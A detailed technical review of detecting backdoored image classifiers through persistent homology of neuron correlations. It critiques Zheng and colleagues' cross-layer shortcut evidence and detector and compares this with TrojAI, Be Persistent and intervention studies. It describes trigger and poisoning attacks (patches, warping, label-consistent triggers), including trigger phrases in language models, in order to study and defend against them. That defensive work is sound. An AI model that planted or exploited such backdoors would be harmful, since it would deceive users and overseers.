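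However, a persistent loop can form without a cross-layer shortcut. The ring in the eight-neuron example had a persistence of 0.911, yet each of its edges linked two neighbouring layers. A shortcut also produces no lasting loop if the first and last neurons of the chain are close to all the neurons between them, because triangles then fill the ring as soon as it forms. Loop persistence is therefore indirect evidence about shortcuts, and testing for them requires measuring the edges themselves.

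### How many layers the edges cross

In their supplement, Zheng and colleagues define an edge's length as the difference between its two neurons' layer numbers, so an edge within one layer has length 0 and an edge from layer 2 to layer 9 has length 7. They ran two tests on the same 140 networks, this time using only images that carried the trigger.

| Edges measured in each network | Result in backdoored networks | p-value |
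|---|---|---|
| The top 1,000 edges that merge components, ranked by death | Longer on average | At most 0.001 |
| The longest edge in each of the 500 most persistent loops | Longer on average | 0.017 |

The averages were low in both groups. Many merging edges connect neurons in the same layer, so a network's average can be less than one layer.

The first result is statistically stronger but harder to interpret. If the "top" edges are those with the largest death values, they are the last to merge components and represent the weakest correlations among the merging edges. A long edge among them may then be a loose connection between two clusters, not the strong link that "shortcut" suggests. The loop test fits the shortcut idea better, but its result is significant only at the 5% level, compared with 1% for the main comparison. The result also depends on which representative loops the algorithm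 returned.

Both tests compare group averages, which a few networks with very long edges may have shifted. Zheng and colleagues found markedly long shortcut edges in only about 10 of the 70 backdoored networks and left the difference between these and the rest for later study. Chen's slides likewise refer to "at least a handful" of networks with clearly long shortcuts and list investigating them as a next step.

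The paper's abstract is less cautious and simply states that backdoored models develop shortcuts from shallow to deep layers. But an auditor who flagged only the 10 backdoored networks with markedly long shortcuts would be right about 80 of the 140 networks, or 57%. The detector that Zheng and colleagues built reached 87% accuracy on similar networks, so it must rely largely on other differences.

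### The proposed explanation and its rivals

Zheng and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to the trigger's simplicity. A small local mark needs little processing, so neurons in early layers can detect it. The final prediction depends heavily on whether the mark is present, so some late neurons should depend strongly on those early ones. They compare this to a reflex arc, the short nerve pathway that lets the body react before the brain processes a signal.

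The explanation is plausible, but the same correlations could arise in other ways. One possibility is that the trigger drives many neurons at once. Suppose that a share $p$ of the images carry the mark, and that the mark raises the activity of two neurons by $d$ standard deviations each. If the neurons are otherwise unrelated, their correlation is

$$\rho=\frac{p(1-p)d^2}{1+p(1-p)d^2}$$

With the mark on a fifth of the images and $d=2$, the correlation is about 0.39, even if neither neuron affects the other. Such correlations would bring together all the neurons that respond to the mark, in any layer, and make components merge earlier. The late neuron must receive information about the mark from earlier layers, but not necessarily from the early neuron it correlates with.

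The formula also shows a problem with the edge-length tests. When every image carries the mark, $p=1$ and the correlation is zero, because the presence of the mark no longer varies. If the tests used an ordinary centred correlation, they could not have detected neurons that switch on and off together with the trigger. If they used an uncentred correlation, as the published timings suggest, any two neurons that are active on every image would appear close together. Either way, the tests do not directly measure the dependence that the explanation describes.

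Training data is another possible cause. The backdoored networks, unlike the clean ones, had been trained on many marked images, so some of the difference could come from exposure to the mark and not from the backdoor. Zheng and colleagues suggest that backdoored networks use spare capacity to learn the trigger, which activates more neurons and raises correlations generally. A useful control would be a third group of networks trained on marked images with their correct labels, since these would have been exposed to the mark but have no backdoor.

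The edge-length evidence comes from a single dataset and a single architecture, ResNet18. This architecture has skip connections, each of which adds the input of a small block of layers to the block's output. A signal can pass through many of these connections with little change, so early and late activity can become correlated even in a clean network.

### Interventions on the network

Correlations alone cannot show whether a backdoor depends on a particular route through the network. A more direct test is to change the route and see whether the backdoor still works. Several studies have run similar tests, but none tested the edges that Zheng and colleagues found.

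In *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) weakened the skip connections of backdoored ResNet18 networks one at a time, multiplying the signal through each by a factor between 0 and 1. When they weakened connections in some middle layers, the attack success rate fell faster than accuracy on clean images. The same layers mattered for both an attack that used a fixed patch and one that slightly warped the whole image.

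Removing the connection in the most important layer had mixed effects:

| Dataset and trigger | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fixed patch | 96.96% → 0% | 92.02% → 14.30% |
| CIFAR-10, warping | 96.82% → 0% | 91.48% → 12.78% |
| Traffic signs, fixed patch | 95.38% → 0.65% | 98.25% → 97.61% |
| Traffic signs, warping | 77.53% → 0% | 96.37% → 22.41% |

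Only the fixed patch on traffic signs gives good evidence that the backdoor needs a route normal classification doesn't. In the other three cases, the network could no longer classify clean images properly, so the backdoor's failure is weak evidence of such a route. Further training on clean images restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 89%, and the attacks still failed.

Weakening all the skip connections during training did not prevent the backdoor. Yang and colleagues also point out that attacks work on networks without skip connections. A backdoor can therefore use these connections when they are available but does not need them. Each skip connection bypasses only a small block, so the results do not establish a single link from the start of the network to its end.

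Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, built such a link deliberately. They added a two-layer branch to a 16-layer network, connecting the input directly to the classifier. They then trained both parts together on poisoned CIFAR-10 images and averaged their predictions. Early in training, the short branch had a higher attack success rate than the main network but lower accuracy on clean images, under all five attacks they tried. After one pass through the data, poisoned images formed a tight cluster in the short branch, while the main network still tended to place them near their true classes.

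This supports the idea that a trigger needs less processing than an ordinary object and that training favours a simple route to the attacker's label. But Zhu and colleagues added the short branch themselves, so their experiment does not show that an unmodified network develops such a route. Nor does it show that the branch's early advantage would leave a long edge in the correlation graph of a fully trained network.

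*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work on tracing a backdoor's path. An active path is a chain of connections from an input to the output in which every neuron is active. In a ReLU network, a neuron with a negative total input blocks every path through it. For any one input, the rest of the network behaves as a linear function, so one can calculate how much each input feature contributes to the prediction.

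Høyheim and colleagues applied this to a small network that classifies computer traffic as harmless or malicious. It had 121 input features, three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights. The trigger was an unusual value, 66, in a field that normally ranges from 62 to 64, and it appeared in 1% of the data. They took the inputs that the network had classified as harmless and grouped them by their features' contributions. One of the two main groups contained 3,233 inputs, all with the value 66. They then compared the paths that each group commonly used and removed the connections on the trigger's paths that ran from the suspicious field to the first hidden layer.

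Before the removal, the network recognised only 5.19% of malicious traffic that carried the trigger. Afterwards it recognised 90.91%, while its accuracy on malicious traffic without the trigger fell from 91.34% to 90.91%. A two-field trigger gave similar results, with recognition rising from 0% to 90.48%.

Cutting the connections disabled the backdoor, so this is causal evidence. But the experiment cut them at the input, where a trigger made of one or two fields is easy to isolate. The result does not identify a direct dependence between an early and a late neuron, and a network with three hidden layers has little room for a long shortcut. The method also needs data that contains the trigger. Høyheim and colleagues add that it cannot distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting or from a genuine correlation between features, so someone who knows the subject has to judge whether the network's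 reliance on a field is suspicious.

Evidence from language models supports the explanation's claim about early detection. In the TrojAI final report, Reese and colleagues describe an experiment on 40 language models with fixed trigger phrases. After each layer, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise when the backdoor was active. In one version of the test, they also added the trigger's last word to the clean inputs so that the probe couldn't succeed just by spotting that word. The probes then did no better than chance at the input, but for most backdoors their performance had levelled off by about the fourth of 32 layers. The median AUC at the best layer was 0.993.

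The signal thus appears early and stays available. Each layer of these models adds its output to a running total that all later layers receive, so activity in early and late layers could be correlated without any special shortcut. A probe can detect that information is present, but it doesn't identify which neurons the model uses to act on it.

### Shortcut learning without an attacker

Even if backdoors cause persistent loops, an auditor needs to know whether anything else causes them. Neural networks often rely on easy but unintended cues in their training data, which researchers call shortcut learning. For example, a network trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to recognise grass instead of cows. The grass then has much the same effect as a trigger, although no attacker is involved.

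Cross-layer shortcuts are links in the correlation graph. They share a name with shortcut learning, which is a relationship between a network and its data, but this does not prove that one produces the other. In *Be Persistent* (2024), Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie applied Zheng and colleagues' method to networks with three kinds of problem to investigate whether the two are connected.

The first was training on "unlearnable" images. The owner of an image adds changes too small to see, so that a network trained on the image learns those changes instead of the content. Dolatabadi and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 in six such ways and trained 70 ResNet18 networks on each altered version and 70 on the original images. The average persistence of loops was 0.0219 in the clean networks and between 0.0284 and 0.0439 in the six other groups, and all the differences were statistically significant.

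The second was bias. They trained networks on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to recognise ten attributes such as blond hair. Blond hair is more common among the women in the collection, so a network can use gender as a cue. For each attribute, they compared ordinary networks with networks trained by a method that reduces dependence on this cue. They trained 100 networks of each kind for blond hair and 10 of each for the other attributes. The average persistence of the five longest-lived loops was higher in the ordinary networks for all ten attributes.

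Third, they trained 70 ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 for each of eight backdoor attacks. The same five-loop measure averaged 0.099 in clean networks and between 0.108 and 0.195 in the backdoored groups.

The table gives examples from all three experiments. The last column estimates how often a randomly chosen network with the problem would have a higher value than a randomly chosen network from the comparison group. This rough estimate uses the published averages and spreads and assumes that the values in each group follow a bell curve.

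| Problem | Comparison group | Networks with the problem | Chance of a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, fixed patch | 0.099 | 0.176 | 97% |
| Backdoor, warping | 0.099 | 0.108 | 58% |
| Unlearnable images (error-minimising noise), ResNet18 | 0.0219 | 0.0439 | 98% |
| Unlearnable images (error-minimising noise), DenseNet-121 | 0.0270 | 0.0241 | 23% |
| Gender bias, blond hair | 0.088 | 0.138 | 84% |
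| Gender bias, youth | 0.089 | 0.095 | 56% |

The rows for unlearnable images use the average over all loops, and the others use the five longest-lived loops, so the two sets of values are not comparable.

High loop persistence is not unique to backdoors. The ordinary blond-hair networks averaged 0.138, the same as networks with a backdoor triggered by a faint reflection in the image. The two groups learned different tasks, so their loops may have different causes, but a threshold set on one task could still flag ordinary networks on another. Dolatabadi and colleagues warn that the raw values are not calibrated and cannot be compared directly between models. Their results support this, since the less biased blond-hair networks averaged 0.088, higher than the 0.077 average for ordinary networks trained to recognise oval faces.

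It is less certain that shortcut learning is the common cause. On DenseNet-121, another image classifier, four of the six kinds of unlearnable image lowered average persistence instead of raising it. The diagrams still differed from those of clean networks in Wasserstein distance, which is based on all the paired points and not just the pair farthest apart. A change in the diagrams therefore seems more dependable than an increase in persistence.

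The comparison groups also differed in other ways. Networks trained on unlearnable images correctly classified only 12% to 25% of normal test images, compared with 87% and 95% for the clean networks of the two architectures, so their diagrams may reflect a general failure to learn the task. The method that reduced bias could have changed the loops for reasons unrelated to gender. In three of the eight backdoor groups, accuracy on clean images was 2 to 3 percentage points higher than in the clean networks, which suggests that the training settings differed. The fixed-patch networks were about as accurate as the clean ones, so this concern does not apply to them.

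Dolatabadi and colleagues also did not measure how many layers the edges in these loops crossed. Their results cast doubt on persistence as a specific sign of a backdoor, but do not show whether long edges between early and late layers are more specific.

### Natural Trojans

TrojAI approached the same problem through work on detectors. Reese and colleagues use the term "natural Trojan" for a weakness that arises without an attacker but could be exploited like a backdoor. The chapter on image models uses "natural vulnerability" instead, because "Trojan" implies intent. It gives the example of a network that classifies buildings in aerial photographs. If schools in the training data often have a soccer field and military bases rarely do, the network may treat the field as a sign of a school. An adversary could then disguise a military base as a school by adding a soccer field.

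The researchers first took each team's best detector and selected the clean models that at least half of these detectors mistook for backdoored ones. Across the first 12 rounds of the programme, this identified 126 of 1,730 clean models, or about 7%. The share was between 4% and 14% in nine of the rounds and at most 3% in the other three.

To find out what these models had in common, the researchers compared their training settings with those of 10,000 random, equally sized groups of clean models. In some rounds, the misjudged models had undergone stronger adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images to make a network harder to fool. In others, many had been trained on the same dataset. In round 5, for instance, half had been trained on just one of the 11 available datasets, a collection of grocery reviews. No pattern held in every round, and many models with the same settings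 were not misjudged. The misjudged models were only candidates for natural vulnerabilities, since a detector can also fail because a dataset is unfamiliar.

The researchers next searched for natural triggers directly. In round 11, the models classified traffic signs, and the planted triggers included small polygons on the signs. The researchers optimised patches to make each model misclassify signs in a consistent way. They repeated the search five times for each model, clean or backdoored, from different random starting points.

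Large patches worked well on nearly all models, probably because they replaced the sign as the main object in the image. Patches that covered 5% to 15% of the sign, like the planted triggers, are a fairer comparison. Some of these had success rates above 80% on backdoored models, but many were rediscoveries of the planted trigger. When a successful patch started from a class that had a planted trigger, it led to the same false label as the trigger 73% of the time. After the researchers excluded patches that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger, no small patch exceeded 80% on any model, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked.

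Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities exist but are weaker than planted backdoors, and that they did not appear to distort the programme's scores. The first conclusion has good support for patches of this kind. The second is less secure because it was tested on round 11, an unusual round in which only one of the 108 clean models had fooled at least half of the detectors. With so few shared mistakes, it is hard to learn much about what causes them.

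A third analysis tried to measure natural vulnerability without designing a patch. It asks how much a model's error rate changes when some incidental property of the input changes but the true class does not. Let $M$ be 1 when the model makes an error and 0 otherwise, $Y$ the true class, and $Z$ a property such as the time of day. The effect of changing $Z$ from $z'$ to $z$ within class $y$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[M\mid Z=z,\,Y=y]-\mathbb{E}[M\mid Z=z',\,Y=y]$$

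The researchers applied this to a network that sorted satellite images into about 60 classes with 67% accuracy. For military facilities, the error rate in images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 differed from the rate at other times by more than 14 standard errors. This figure is so large partly because the researchers tried many time windows and reported the one with the largest difference. The formula measures a causal effect only if the properties are independent of one another and of the true class. Images taken at a certain hour may come disproportionately from certain regions, in which case the hour itself might not cause the errors.

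Reese and colleagues did not test whether models with higher vulnerability scores cause more false alarms, and they leave this to future work. They suggest training clean models on data in which an incidental cue predicts the class to varying degrees, for example by including more schools with soccer fields. The same models could also be used to test whether loop persistence and long cross-layer edges increase with the cue's strength when there is no attacker.

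## How the signature becomes a detector

The comparison of 140 networks used images containing the trigger, which an auditor does not have. To build a practical detector, Zheng and colleagues replace those images with altered copies of a few clean ones. They then train a small classifier to predict from a network's persistence diagram whether it has a backdoor.

### The algorithm

The detector learns from reference models, so someone must first collect or train networks that are known to be clean or backdoored. Each one comes with a few clean images. The training procedure is as follows:

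1. Take one reference model and its clean images.
2. Make many copies of each image and change a single pixel in each copy.
3. Feed all the copies to the model and record the activation of every neuron.
4. Build the correlation graph and compute its persistence diagram.
5. Reduce the diagram to 12 numbers, called features.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 for the other reference models, then train a classifier to predict from the 12 features whether a model is clean or backdoored.

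To audit a new model, one carries out steps 2 to 5 on it and gives its 12 features to the trained classifier.

The classifier is a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network that passes its inputs through a few layers of neurons and returns a score. Its inputs come only from the diagram and include no images, weights or layer numbers. The detector therefore does not look for cross-layer shortcuts directly, and two networks with the same diagram get the same score even if only one has strong links between early and late layers.

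The detector uses only altered clean images, even for the reference models. Reese and colleagues summarise the method as finding loops in neuron activations on triggered inputs, but that describes the earlier comparison of 140 networks.

### Changing one pixel

Zheng and colleagues describe step 2 in two slightly different ways. In the main paper, they change each pixel or small patch of an image in turn. In the supplement, the algorithm picks a pixel at random, draws a new value for it from the allowed range, and repeats this a set number of times.

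An MNIST image has 28 × 28 pixels, so a full pass produces 784 copies of the image. Drawing 784 pixels at random would produce as many copies but miss about 37% of the pixels, because some would be drawn more than once. Missing those pixels could matter if the trigger is a small mark in one corner.

The algorithm puts the copies of all the images into one pool before it computes correlations. This mixes two kinds of variation. If $\bar v_i$ is the average activation of neuron $i$ over all the copies of one image, the covariance of two neurons splits into two parts:

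$$\operatorname{Cov}(v_i,v_j)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}(\bar v_i,\bar v_j)}_{\text{between images}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(v_i,v_j\mid \text{image})\big]}_{\text{among copies of one image}}$$

Switching to a different image usually changes a neuron's activation far more than altering one pixel does, so variation between images tends to dominate the pooled correlation. Suppose two neurons vary independently from image to image, each with variance 1, but respond identically to pixel changes, which add 0.01 to each variance. Their pooled correlation is 0.01/1.01, or about 0.01, so it barely reflects their shared response to the pixels.

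By contrast, if two neurons are silent on all the clean images and a bright pixel in one corner makes them respond in proportion to each other, their correlation is 1, however weak their responses are. This is because correlation rescales each neuron's activity by its own variation, and here all the variation comes from the altered copies.

### What inputs without the trigger can reveal

It is surprising that this procedure works at all, because clean and backdoored networks perform the same on clean images, a problem Chen lists among the main challenges of detection. In the eight-neuron example, the ring that distinguished the backdoored network vanished when no input carried the trigger.

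One possible explanation is that some altered pixels resemble a small part of the trigger. If the trigger fits in a 5 by 5 pixel corner, about 3% of the changes to an MNIST image fall inside that corner. A neuron that detects the trigger might respond weakly to one of its pixels, and the rescaling described above would make even a weak response count. But the neuron might not respond at all, because a single pixel is far from the whole trigger.

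Training on poisoned images may instead change the correlations throughout the network. Zheng and colleagues similarly suggest that backdoored networks use spare capacity to learn the trigger. In that case, almost any inputs could reveal the difference, and altering pixels in the clean images might add little.

Two controls could help separate these explanations. One would change only pixels in the centre of the image, where the trigger never appeared, and check whether the detector still worked. The other would use only the unaltered clean images. Zheng and colleagues do not report either test.

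The repeat of the 140-network comparison with altered clean images shows only that the two groups still differ on average, which is much weaker than being able to classify individual networks. With 70 networks in each group, a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations is enough for significance at the 1% level. If the values in each group follow a bell curve, a feature with this difference has an AUC of only 0.62, and a single feature would need a difference of about 2.7 standard deviations to reach an AUC of 0.97.

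### How many inputs are enough

The sample-size theorem in the previous section requires about 36,000 inputs for each of the 140 networks to keep the error in the diagrams to at most 0.1 when $R=r=1$. A full pass over 47 MNIST images produces slightly more, but the theorem does not cover these inputs as one might hope.

The proof begins with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of independent values is likely to stray from its expected value. For each pair of neurons, Zheng and colleagues apply it to the average of $\psi$, the function that compares two activations. They then add up the chances of failure over all pairs and all networks to limit the chance that any average is inaccurate. By the stability theorem, small errors in the correlations cause only small errors in the diagram.

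The numbers of networks and neurons have little effect because the formula depends only on their logarithms. The published constant of 16 is approximate. Hoeffding's inequality gives about 32 if $\psi$ can range from $-R$ to $R$, and 8 if $\psi$ is never negative, so the true requirement could be twice or half what the formula gives.

The choice of $r$ matters far more. It can equal $R$ only if every neuron responds at full strength to every input. If each activation is either 0 or 1, $\psi$ multiplies raw activations, and the least active neuron fires on a tenth of the inputs, then $r$ is 0.1 and the required number of inputs grows 10,000-fold to about 361 million.

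The formula can also be solved for the error that $n$ inputs guarantee:

$$\varepsilon=\frac{4R^3}{r^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{Nm^2}{\delta}}$$

With 200 independent images and $R=r=1$, the guaranteed error is 1.34. That guarantee is useless because the uncentred distance between two neurons can't exceed 1 when activations are never negative.

Making more copies does not solve the problem, because the theorem assumes independent draws and 784 copies of one digit are not 784 independent digits. Statisticians estimate the effective size of such a sample from $k$, the number of images, $c$, the number of copies of each, and $\tau$, the share of the variance that lies between images:

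$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{kc}{1+(c-1)\tau}$$

If 99% of a neuron's variance lies between images, 47 images with 784 copies each are worth only about 47 independent inputs.

The theorem still applies in a narrower sense. Once the images are fixed, randomly chosen pixel changes are independent of one another, so enough copies will give an accurate diagram for altered versions of those images, but not for images in general.

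The detector can still work, because the theorem covers the worst case and typical errors are much smaller. For instance, a true Pearson correlation of 0.65 estimated from 200 independent images has a standard error of about 0.04. The classifier also only needs diagrams that differ between clean and backdoored networks, even if those diagrams are inaccurate. An error that shifts every network's diagram in the same way does no harm, as long as the reference models and the audited model go through the same procedure.

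### The 12 features

Zheng and colleagues name three kinds of feature: maximum persistence, average death and average mid-life (the midpoint between birth and death). They refer readers to the supplement for the complete list of 12, but the supplement does not contain it. The supplement also lacks the results they promise for a more powerful way of learning from persistence diagrams.

The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) calls the backdoor detector very similar to the work of Corneanu and colleagues, who had predicted test performance from average persistence and average mid-life. If the points of a diagram have average birth $\bar b$ and average death $\bar d$, their average persistence is $\bar d-\bar b$ and their average mid-life is $(\bar b+\bar d)/2$.

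For components, any one of these three averages determines the other two. Every component is born at 0, so its persistence equals its death, and its mid-life is half of that.

The maximum persistence of a network's loops is sensitive to a single unusual ring of neurons, while the average mostly reflects the many short-lived loops. For example, a network with one loop of persistence 0.4 and 99 loops of persistence 0.01 has a maximum of 0.4 but an average of only about 0.014.

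This also affects how reliable the features are. If no distance between neurons is off by more than $\varepsilon$, then maximum persistence is off by at most $2\varepsilon$, by the stability theorem, and the average death of components by at most $\varepsilon$. Averages over loops have no such bound, because tiny errors can create many new short-lived loops. For example, a diagram with a single loop, born at 0.2 and dying at 0.6, has an average mid-life of 0.4. Adding nine loops that are born at 0.80 and die at 0.81 moves the diagram by a bottleneck distance of only 0.005 but raises the average mid-life to about 0.76.

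### Results on ordinary patch triggers

Zheng and colleagues tested the detector on four sets of networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10. One set contained 140 LeNet5 networks, a small early image classifier, and the other three contained 120 networks each. Half of the networks in each set had a one-to-one backdoor, for which the attacker put a λ-shaped mark in a random corner of each poisoned image. The poisoning rate was 20%.

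As with MNIST, they kept only the CIFAR-10 networks that met minimum standards, here an attack success rate of at least 87% and clean accuracy of at least 80%. Clean and backdoored networks had the same average accuracy on clean test images, 99% on MNIST and 84% on CIFAR-10, so a general difference in test performance can't explain the results.

They compared the topological detector with four others:

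- Neural Cleanse uses trigger inversion. It searches for patterns that change the network's prediction and flags the network if one of them is a clear outlier.
- DFTND creates images that strongly excite the layer before the output. It flags the network if that layer's activity differs enough from its activity on the original images.
- ULP, short for "universal litmus patterns", optimises a few images so that a classifier can distinguish clean from backdoored networks by their outputs on those images.
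- The raw-correlation detector trains a classifier on simple summaries of the correlation matrix, without persistent homology.

The table gives the average AUC of each detector.

| Networks | Topological | Raw correlation | ULP | Neural Cleanse | DFTND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet5 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| MNIST, ResNet18 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
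| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The topological detector had the highest AUC on all four sets, and its accuracy ranged from 84% to 93%. No other detector exceeded 72% accuracy on any set.

Some of the competing detectors may have been at a disadvantage. Neural Cleanse normally searches for one pattern that makes a network give images of every class the same label, but these triggers worked on only one source class. It also isn't trained on reference models, while the topological detector was trained on about 100. DFTND had an AUC of exactly 0.50 on both MNIST sets, with no variation between repeats. A detector that gives every network the same score would produce this result, so DFTND may not have worked in this setup. The fairest comparisons are with ULP and the raw-correlation detector, which also learned from labelled networks.

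Zheng and colleagues used 80% of each set of networks for training and 20% for testing, which left small test sets of 28 networks for LeNet5 or 24 for the other kinds. They repeated each experiment five times. If they drew a new random split each time, the five test sets together would have covered about two-thirds of the networks.

With 24 test networks, one mistake changes the accuracy by more than 4 percentage points. A detector that classifies 21 of the 24 correctly has a measured accuracy of 87.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 96%. Repeating the experiment narrows this range somewhat, but not as much as testing on five separate sets of networks would.

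Small test sets also help to explain why the AUC and accuracy differ. For ResNet18 on MNIST, the AUC was 0.97 but the accuracy was 87%. In a test set with 12 clean and 12 backdoored networks, there are 144 clean-backdoored pairs, and an AUC of 0.97 means that the detector ranks about four of them in the wrong order. With four wrong pairs, the best possible threshold misclassifies at most two networks. An accuracy of 87% corresponds to about three mistakes, so the gap may be due to a single network near the threshold.

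More reference models might improve the detector, but Zheng and colleagues did not vary the number. Reese and colleagues describe a test that did vary it for a related method, TopoTrigger. This method uses topology in trigger inversion to favour compact triggers, then classifies networks by the triggers it recovers. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of reference models.

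### What topology adds to the correlations

The raw-correlation detector and the topological detector start from the same correlation matrix, so comparing them should show whether persistent homology is worth using. The raw-correlation detector reduces the matrix to eight numbers. Five are its largest singular values, which measure the strongest overall patterns in the matrix. The other three are Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), which Zheng and colleagues compute after thresholding the entries at the 25th, 50th or 75th percentile.

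The Frobenius norms depend on how many strong and weak correlations there are, but not on how they fit together. Consider two ways of linking six neurons, in which strongly linked pairs are at distance 0.4 and all others are at distance 0.7:

| | One ring of six | Two groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly linked pairs | 6 | 6 |
| Three Frobenius norms | Same | Same |
| Second-largest singular value | 1.0 | 1.3 |
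| Average death of components | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Maximum loop persistence | 0.3 | No loop |

The two arrangements have the same norms but different persistence diagrams. Their singular values also differ, so the raw-correlation detector has some information about structure too.

With 16 neurons, all eight numbers can be the same for networks with different diagrams. Suppose the neurons sit on a 4-by-4 grid, and each has a strong link to every other neuron in its row and column. Another arrangement, the Shrikhande graph, also gives each neuron six strong links and has exactly the same singular values. With the same two distances as before, the grid has nine independent loops and the Shrikhande graph has two. But average death, average mid-life and maximum persistence are the same for both, so only a feature that reflects the number of loops would distinguish them.

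A persistence diagram can therefore contain information that the eight numbers don't, and the differences in AUC suggest that some of it is useful. The topological detector's AUC was higher by 0.27 on LeNet5, 0.42 on MNIST with ResNet18, 0.16 on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 and 0.27 on DenseNet-121. The 0.16 difference is the least certain. With 12 networks of each kind, an AUC of 0.81 has a standard error of about 0.09 for a single test set.

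The experiment does not support Zheng and colleagues' further conclusion that the topological approach captures shortcuts that cannot be found by inspecting the correlation matrix directly. Neither detector receives layer numbers, so neither can distinguish a strong correlation across many layers from one within a single layer. A direct test would give a classifier the average and highest correlations between each pair of layers, which are easy to compute from the matrix.

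The comparison also does not show that loops are necessary. The average death of components, one of the two features that stood out among the 140 networks, needs no triangles and can be calculated without persistent homology. The deaths are the lengths of the edges in the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of edges with the smallest total length that connects all the neurons. If most of the detector's success came from this feature, a method that needs much less computation would work nearly as well. Training one detector on component features and another on loop features would show whether loops are needed, but Zheng and colleagues report results only for all 12 features together.

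The advantage over raw correlations also depends on the attack. When Zheng and colleagues used label-consistent triggers, both detectors reached an AUC of 1.00.

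## How far detection carries over to other triggers, architectures and kinds of model

An auditor who has reference models with a new kind of backdoor can retrain a topological detector on them. Without such models, the auditor has to rely on transfer, which means using a detector trained on one kind of backdoor to find another. Retraining tests whether the new backdoor leaves a signature at all. Transfer is closer to a real audit because attackers choose their own triggers and don't disclose them.

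Zheng and colleagues tested only retraining. In each of their experiments, the reference models and the test models had the same kind of trigger.

### Label-consistent triggers

One of these experiments used the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues on CIFAR-10. Zheng and colleagues poisoned 20% of one class, distorting the images and adding faint marks in all four corners. They then trained 54 clean and 57 backdoored networks. (The text calls these ResNet32, but the results table calls them ResNet18.)

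| Detector | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Topological | 1.00 | 100% |
| Raw correlation | 1.00 | 96% |
| ULP | 0.81 | 78% |
| DFTND | 0.50 | 58% |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.41 | 55% |

Topology added almost nothing here, since the raw-correlation detector ranked the networks just as well. That detector's 96% accuracy is about one mistake in a test set of 22 networks, and because its ranking was essentially perfect, a better threshold would have avoided it.

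These networks may also have been easy to tell apart for reasons other than the backdoor. ULP's AUC was 0.81 here, compared with only 0.55 for ordinary patches on CIFAR-10 ResNets. Only the backdoored networks were trained on distorted images, which could change the correlations by itself. Zheng and colleagues give each group's average accuracy for the patch experiments, but here they state only that every network scored at least 75% on clean images. Training a third group on the distorted images without the marks would show how much the distortion matters.

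### Models from the first TrojAI round

Zheng and colleagues also used public models from the first round of the TrojAI competition. These networks sort artificial traffic signs, pasted onto photographs of roads, into five classes. The trigger is a polygon on the sign. It appears in 5% to 50% of the training images and makes the network assign signs from every class to the same target class.

| Networks and measure | Topological | ULP | Neural Cleanse | DFTND |
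|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, AUC | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| ResNet, accuracy | 77% | 63% | 63% | 38% |
| DenseNet, AUC | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| DenseNet, accuracy | 62% | 63% | 47% | 49% |

The topological detector was clearly the best on ResNets. The comparison with Neural Cleanse is fairer here than in the earlier tests, because these triggers affect every class. On DenseNets, however, the topological detector's lead in AUC was small, and its accuracy was no better than ULP's. Zheng and colleagues give no results for the raw-correlation detector on these models, so it is unclear how much persistent homology contributed, even on ResNets.

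The architecture may explain part of the drop. A DenseNet passes each layer's output directly to all later layers in the same block, so early and late neurons could be strongly correlated even in a clean network. That would make a cross-layer shortcut harder to detect. But the detector reached an AUC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10 DenseNets, so the architecture can't be the whole explanation.

The triggers were also more varied. All the backdoored networks in the earlier patch experiments had the same λ mark. TrojAI generated its polygons at random, with different shapes, sizes and colours, according to *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020), so a test model's polygon was unlikely to match any in the reference models. The competition data therefore required a mild form of transfer, from some polygons to others.

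Later rounds were harder. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* notes that Rounds 2 and 3 had up to 25 classes, and that the trigger sometimes affected only one or two of them. These rounds also introduced filter triggers, which change the whole image as an Instagram filter does. Changing one pixel at a time might imitate part of a polygon, but it can't imitate a filter. The topological detector should therefore do poorly on filters if it depends on partly setting off the trigger, though it might still work if it depends on a general change in the network's correlations. Zheng and colleagues did not test it on these rounds.

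### Eight attacks in an independent experiment

No independent group appears to have published a test of the complete 12-feature detector. The closest substitute is the comparison of eight attacks in *Be Persistent*, which measured the average persistence of each network's five longest-lived loops but did not train a detector.

If we again assume bell curves, we can still use the published averages and spreads to estimate roughly this one feature's AUC for each attack and how well a threshold chosen for one attack transfers to the others. Suppose an auditor has reference models only for the fixed patch and sets the threshold at 0.1375, halfway between the clean and fixed-patch averages. The last column estimates the share of each group above this threshold.

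| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Average persistence | Estimated AUC | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean networks) | 91.5% | – | 0.099 | – | 6% |
| Slight warping of the image | 90.4% | 98.6% | 0.108 | 0.58 | 21% |
| Pattern blended into the image | 90.6% | 83.8% | 0.119 | 0.70 | 26% |
| Patch for use on physical objects | 93.5% | 96.6% | 0.127 | 0.77 | 36% |
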